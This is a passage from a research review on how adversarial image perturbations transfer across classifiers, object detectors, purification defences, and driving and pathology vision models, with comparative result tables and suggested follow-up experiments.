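Researchers now test attacks against diffusion purification where they once used HGD and random resizing. On Mixer-B, the diverse-inputs and patch-wise attacks both succeed on every image when there is no defence. In a grey-box test, the purifier DiffPure cut their success rates to 47.6% and 58.5%, respectively. Regional noise thus survives purification somewhat better, though the patch-wise attack still fails on more than 40% of images. Pan and colleagues' attack changes only the low-frequency part of an image generator's internal code, and its success rate fell only from 96.4% to 89.6%. It has no per-pixel budget, so its success rate can't be compared directly with the other two.

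Purification appears more effective against weaker attacks. Amerehi and Healy attacked a ResNet-50 by perturbing image pixels, which reduced its accuracy from 76.7% to 1.2%. Purification restored it to 64.3%, but the perturbations were very small.

Attackers with access to the purifier do much better, as they did against random resizing. *DiffAttack* (2023) beats earlier attacks on purifiers by a large margin, partly by distorting the intermediate images of the cleaning process. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that purifiers are robust mainly because of their randomness. It finds that they are poor at removing the perturbation when the attacker knows the random draws.

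Coarse structure also matters here. *TARO* (2026) tests purifiers on CIFAR-10 with DiffBreak, an attack that uses low-frequency changes, limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, and averages gradients over 20 random runs. Two standard purification methods dropped to 0.0% accuracy, while the paper's own purifier stayed substantially more robust. The test covered only 64 images, averaged over three trials, because each attack takes so much computation. It also doesn't show how much of the damage is due to low frequencies, since DiffBreak's size limit differs from an ordinary attack's too. A fixed column pattern would test the same weakness with far less computation because it needs no gradients through the purifier.

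## Transfer to object detectors and other tasks

Li and colleagues followed up their low-level hypothesis with one experiment outside image classification, in which they attacked an object detector with perturbations made on a semantic segmentation model.

The attack used DeepLab-v3+, a segmentation model with an Xception-65 backbone, as its source model and ran on images from Pascal VOC 2012, a set of photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. The target was Faster R-CNN, a detector with a VGG16 backbone, trained on VOC 2007 and on COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes. The test photographs came from VOC 2012, excluding any that also appear in VOC 2007.

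| Attack | Detector's mAP | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | |
| Fast gradient sign | 43.1 | 26.1 |
| MIM (momentum) | 41.6 | 27.6 |
| DIM (momentum and diverse inputs) | 36.2 | 33.0 |
| RHP | 31.6 | 37.6 |

RHP removes 54% of the detector's mAP and DIM removes 48%. This is a good result for a universal perturbation.

The 4.6-point lead over DIM may be partly due to DIM's settings, though. In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) used DIM to make perturbations on three classifiers and tested them on five detectors. When they went from 20 small steps to 100 larger ones, the detectors' average mAP fell from 20.3 to 15.6. Extra steps often make a perturbation fit its source model too closely to transfer well between classifiers, but Lu and colleagues did not see this effect across tasks.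 Li and colleagues used DIM's default settings, so a longer run might have closed the gap.

More importantly, the experiment uses only one detector, and that detector has no defence, so the result does not show that regional noise defeats defended detectors. The comparison also includes no other universal attack, so it cannot separate the benefit of regional structure from that of using one pattern for all images.

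The detector test also omits random columns. On the ensemble-trained classifier, they did 57% as much damage as RHP. If the same were true here, random columns would lower the detector's mAP by about 21 points, to 48, without using the segmentation model. Much of the apparent transfer between tasks would then be a general sensitivity to stripes. Independent noise does far less damage. In *TransRPN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021), random noise with a budget of 15 lowered the mAP of nine undefended detectors by only 1 to 3 points.

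### Shared features and separate outputs

Most detectors consist of a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and further modules that turn those features into boxes and labels. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) describes the usual practice of training the backbone as an ImageNet classifier first and then training the whole detector on detection data. A detector's early layers therefore start out as a classifier's early layers. Segmentation models often start the same way, so a perturbation that distorts the features these layers extract could disrupt classification, detection or segmentation.

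Li and colleagues used two models with different backbones, so their perturbation had to exploit similar features rather than identical weights. But both models had learned to recognise the same 20 kinds of object in similar photographs, which probably made transfer easier than one would expect from the change of task.

The rest of the detector could block the transfer. Faster R-CNN has two stages: a region proposal network marks regions that may contain an object, and a second network classifies each region and adjusts its box. One-stage detectors such as SSD and YOLO predict boxes and classes directly. Most detectors of both kinds finish with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and discards others that overlap it heavily. A segmentation or classification loss has no term for box position, so an attack that maximises one is not directly optimised to move boxes.

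Each object also has many candidate boxes, and the detector can still find the object if one good candidate survives. Suppose ten boxes cover a dog and the attack suppresses each with probability 0.9. If the outcomes were independent, all ten would be suppressed only 35% of the time. But overlapping boxes share most of their features, so they tend to fail together. A perturbation that covers the whole image also reaches every candidate, wherever the object is.

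Li, Chang and colleagues tested which parts of a detector make the best target for a transfer attack. They attacked a region proposal network with a VGG16 backbone in three ways: by lowering its confidence scores, by pushing its boxes away from the right positions, and by making its intermediate features differ from those of the clean image. These are the mAP scores on COCO, on a scale of 0 to 100:

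| Target of the attack | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47 | 58 | 40 |
| Confidence scores | 2 | 36 | 34 |
| Box positions | 2 | 22 | 27 |
| Intermediate features | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All three attacks almost completely disable the detector that shares the source's backbone, but only the attack on features works nearly as well on the other two detectors. This strongly supports the idea that perturbations transfer between detectors through shared features. It also shows that outputs such as scores and box positions are a poor target for an attacker who does not know which detector is in use.

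### Attacks on features without regions

Lu and colleagues also attack intermediate features, but they compute the perturbation on an ordinary classifier. Their method, dispersion reduction, lowers the standard deviation of the values in one layer, which makes objects harder to detect, much as lowering a photograph's contrast does. It needs no labels or task-specific loss.

For example, suppose a layer outputs the values (4, 0, 0), and a later unit applies the weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) to detect this pattern. The unit's output is 4. If the attack halves the spread of the values around their mean, they become roughly (2.67, 0.67, 0.67) and the output falls to 2. The output would weaken in the same way whether the unit helps to classify an image, draw a box or read text.

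The attack was strongest on VGG16's middle layers. Lu and colleagues suggest that ε limits how far an attacker can reduce the spread in the first layers, while the last layers have little spread left to remove. This complicates the low-level hypothesis, because the features that best help an attack transfer between tasks may come from layers well after the first edge filters.

At ε = 16, dispersion reduction lowered the five detectors' average mAP to 12.8. The best older attack, TI-DIM, which adds gradient smoothing to DIM, lowered it to 16.7. However, that figure averages TI-DIM's 20-step and 100-step runs, while dispersion reduction always had 100 steps. With 100 steps, TI-DIM averages 14.7, which shrinks dispersion reduction's lead from about 4 points to 2.

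In the same results, DIM and TI-DIM at 100 steps differ only in the smoothing, so comparing them tests the effect of regional correlation on detectors. The next table shows their results averaged over three source classifiers and two datasets. The Mask R-CNN row leaves out one of the six cases because DIM's score there, 44.6, is probably a misprint, as DIM reached 27.7 with fewer steps.

| Undefended detector | mAP under DIM | mAP under TI-DIM | mAP under dispersion reduction |
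|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 32.3 |
| RetinaNet | 13.1 | 12.7 | 10.1 |
| SSD | 13.0 | 14.1 | 8.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 8.6 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 8.3 | 7.3 | 5.1 |

Smoothing strengthens the attack on YOLOv3 in all six cases but never on SSD, and its average benefit across the table is about 1 point. The same kind of smoothing nearly tripled the error rate on the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet. Correlating neighbouring pixels therefore seems to matter much less against undefended detectors than against that defended classifier.

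Lu and colleagues also tested their perturbations on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, using 100 images per task and treating the service's output on the clean images as correct. With VGG16 as the source model, image labeling accuracy fell to 23% under dispersion reduction and 39% under DIM. The service recognized 4.1% of words correctly under dispersion reduction and 16.1% under DIM. For object detection, relative mAP fell to 32.9 under dispersion reduction and 36.5 under DIM. A perturbation made with a public image classifier can therefore disrupt text recognition, which is further from image classification than object detection is.

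An attacker can do even better by using part of a detector as the source model. Li, Chang and colleagues compared their attack, TransRPN, with dispersion reduction on small COCO images, where the nine detectors had a clean mAP of 18 to 28. Dispersion reduction lowered this to 6 to 19, and TransRPN lowered it to 0 to 5. On full-size images, TransRPN with a VGG16 source reduced mAP to at most 4 on the four versions of Faster R-CNN and to 4 to 16 on the SSD and YOLO models. It also worked on instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, lowering Mask R-CNN's score from 54 to 2 and YOLACT's from 49 to 7.

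The choice of source model still matters. SSD with a ResNet-50 backbone kept 16 of its 42 points when the perturbations were generated on VGG16, but 31 when they were generated on ResNet-50, even though the ResNet-50 source had the same architecture as the detector's backbone.

These results show that an attack can disable many undefended detectors without a region partition. Neither group measured whether the pixels of its perturbations vary together, so some regional correlation could have arisen by itself. The results are not directly comparable with Faster R-CNN's score of 31.6 under RHP because the detectors, photographs and budgets differ.

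Li, Chang and colleagues also tested two ways of cleaning images before detection, random resizing with padding and JPEG compression. Both helped only slightly. Even at a JPEG quality of 20 out of 100, mAP stayed below 25 when VGG16 was the source model. Regional noise would have little room to improve on this result, because a perturbation with no regional design already gets past both defenses.

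### Universal perturbations and newer detectors

The most natural method to compare with RHP on detectors is G-UAP, a universal perturbation from 2019 that targets the region proposal network. According to Nguyen and colleagues, G-UAP lowers the network's confidence in objects and raises its confidence in background, so that it mistakes objects for background. Like RHP, G-UAP limits the change to each pixel, but it does not divide the image into regions. The two have apparently never been compared on the same detector. Nguyen and colleagues list no public code for G-UAP and do not include it in their experiments.

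They did test how well another attack, EBAD, transfers to newer detectors. EBAD computes a separate perturbation for each image on several detectors at once. The targets included GLIP and Grounding DINO, two detectors trained on images paired with text. The table gives the percentage of mAP that each detector lost at a budget of 10, when the attacker used four older detectors as sources:

| Detector | Random noise | EBAD |
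|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3% | 23.3% |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 25.5% |
| RTMDet-X | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5% | 6.1% |

The newest detectors lose the least. Transformers alone can't explain this, because DETR uses one and loses slightly more than Faster R-CNN. Newer detectors also have different backbones and much more training data, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

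The test was fairly gentle because EBAD is designed to change labels rather than lower mAP, and Nguyen and colleagues allowed it only ten rounds of adjustment. An attack on intermediate features could produce much higher figures, and no one has tested a fixed pattern of columns on these detectors. Grounding DINO loses only 2.5% of its mAP under independent noise, so adding random columns of the same size would easily isolate the effect of regional structure.

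### Adversarially trained detectors

Adversarial training can also be applied to object detectors, but early results were too optimistic. Li, Chen and Hu retested three defences on Pascal VOC with 20-step PGD at ε = 8. One of them, AARD, had a published score of 41.5 under attack, but it scored 0.7 when they used the released code and model and reduced only the attack's step size. AARD relies on a network that recognises adversarial images, and this network failed to recognise those made with smaller steps.

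The other two defences were more robust, though neither clearly beat plain adversarial training. Li, Chen and Hu achieved a larger improvement by changing how the backbone was pretrained. Earlier work had pretrained the backbone on clean ImageNet images and used adversarial training only for the detection stage. Li, Chen and Hu started from a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet, then continued adversarial training on the whole detector, with a lower learning rate for the backbone.

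These are their results on COCO at ε = 4, for an attack that maximises the detector's classification loss with full access. Each cell gives average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5, first on clean images and then under attack:

| Training | Faster R-CNN | FCOS (one-stage) | DN-DETR (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 / 0.1 | 60.9 / 1.4 | 61.9 / 0.2 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 41.2 / 18.6 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 44.8 / 18.4 |
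| Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 49.1 / 27.7 |
| Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 / 32.4 | 53.8 / 31.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

The choice of backbone affects robustness more than the type of detector does. With the same robust backbone, the three detectors score within 3 points of one another under attack, although they find objects in different ways. Li, Chen and Hu explain this through error amplification, since a robust backbone limits the disturbance before it reaches the detection modules.

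Attacking box positions alone did much less damage than maximising the classification loss. Faster R-CNN with the robust ResNet-50 kept 40.5 points under the first attack and 25.5 under the second. Most of the additional errors were missed objects and boxes drawn on background, so an attack made on a classifier can do serious harm without moving boxes.

Transfer attacks also work on these detectors. DN-DETR with the robust ResNet-50 fell from 49.1 to about 34 under perturbations from Faster R-CNN and FCOS with the same backbone, and to 35.3–35.9 under those from detectors with ConvNeXt-T. Li, Chen and Hu conclude that transfer is easier between detectors with the same backbone, but the difference on this target is only about 2 points, so a robust source with a different backbone appears almost as useful to an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues found that a shared backbone helped inconsistently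 on undefended detectors.

Every attack in these experiments computes a new perturbation for each image. Nobody appears to have tested columns, blocks, low-frequency noise or any universal perturbation of the whole image on an adversarially trained detector, whether convolutional or transformer-based. At ε = 4, PGD can search column patterns too, so a fixed column pattern from another model would probably do less damage than the attack in the table.

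The COCO tests stop at a budget of 4, so the outcome at RHP's usual budget of 16 is as hard to predict as it is for current robust classifiers. The first experiment would test RHP, random columns and independent static on the robust Faster R-CNN and DN-DETR at budgets from 4 to 16, ideally with a robust source model as well.

Recent work on defended detectors concentrates on patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences on 11 detectors, including the transformer detector Deformable DETR. They smoothed their universal patches with a penalty on total variation. Without a defence, the patches reduced Deformable DETR's average precision on people to 4.6, the lowest of all the detectors. The best defence raised it to 66.9. But patches have no per-pixel budget, and they did not compare smoothed patches with unsmoothed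 ones. A defence that finds and removes a patch may also be of little use against noise that covers the whole image.

### Stripes from rolling-shutter cameras

A camera can also add stripes to an image. A rolling-shutter sensor records rows one after another, so rapidly changing light can leave horizontal bands. These bands resemble the row partition that Li and colleagues tested, since pixels in the same row receive similar changes in light.

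*They See Me Rollin'* (2021) measured the effect of such bands on two object detectors, using two video datasets. On SSD, the attack hid up to 75% of objects in the input frames. It was also harder to notice than blinding the whole camera, based on several measures of how unusual the frames looked.

This is the most direct evidence that stripes can harm a detector outside a purely digital test, but it does little to explain why. Light isn't limited to a change of 16 levels per pixel, and a bright band can wash out part of an object completely. The detector may then fail because information is missing, rather than because it is especially sensitive to stripes. Distinguishing these causes would require testing bands and unstructured noise of equal strength on the same frames. The 75% is also the highest figure for one detector and counts hidden objects, so it can't be compared with a 54% fall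 in mAP.

### Driving models and pathology models

Two recent studies of larger models report strong transfer, but neither shows that the patterns are regionally homogeneous. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) placed patches on bus shelters and billboards in a driving simulator to attack three vision-language models that recommend driving actions. Patches made for one model kept 73% to 91% of their effectiveness on another. Each patch was optimised from random noise, and the results include no measure of whether neighbouring pixels are similar.

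The pathology result is closer to RHP because it uses a universal perturbation with a fixed budget. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed one pattern, at ε = 20, for images of human tissue. They optimized it to maximize the difference between the clean and attacked images' features in UNI2-h, a large vision transformer that extracts features from such images. Classification accuracy based on UNI2-h's features fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to chance for nine tissue types. The same pattern reduced accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% on Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% on Prov-GigaPath, without access to either model. Random noise with the same limit had almost no effect.

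The pattern often has a visible grid, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the way vision transformers divide an image into squares, here 14 × 14 pixels, before processing it. A grid may look like the block partition of Li and colleagues, but its variance can be within regions rather than between them. If the same fine pattern repeats in every square, all the squares have the same average change, so H, the share of variance between regions, is 0 when each square counts as a region. If each square is nearly uniform and differs from its neighbours, H is close to 1. Wang and colleagues don't report a measurement that would distinguish these cases, but anyone with the pattern could calculate H in a few lines of code.
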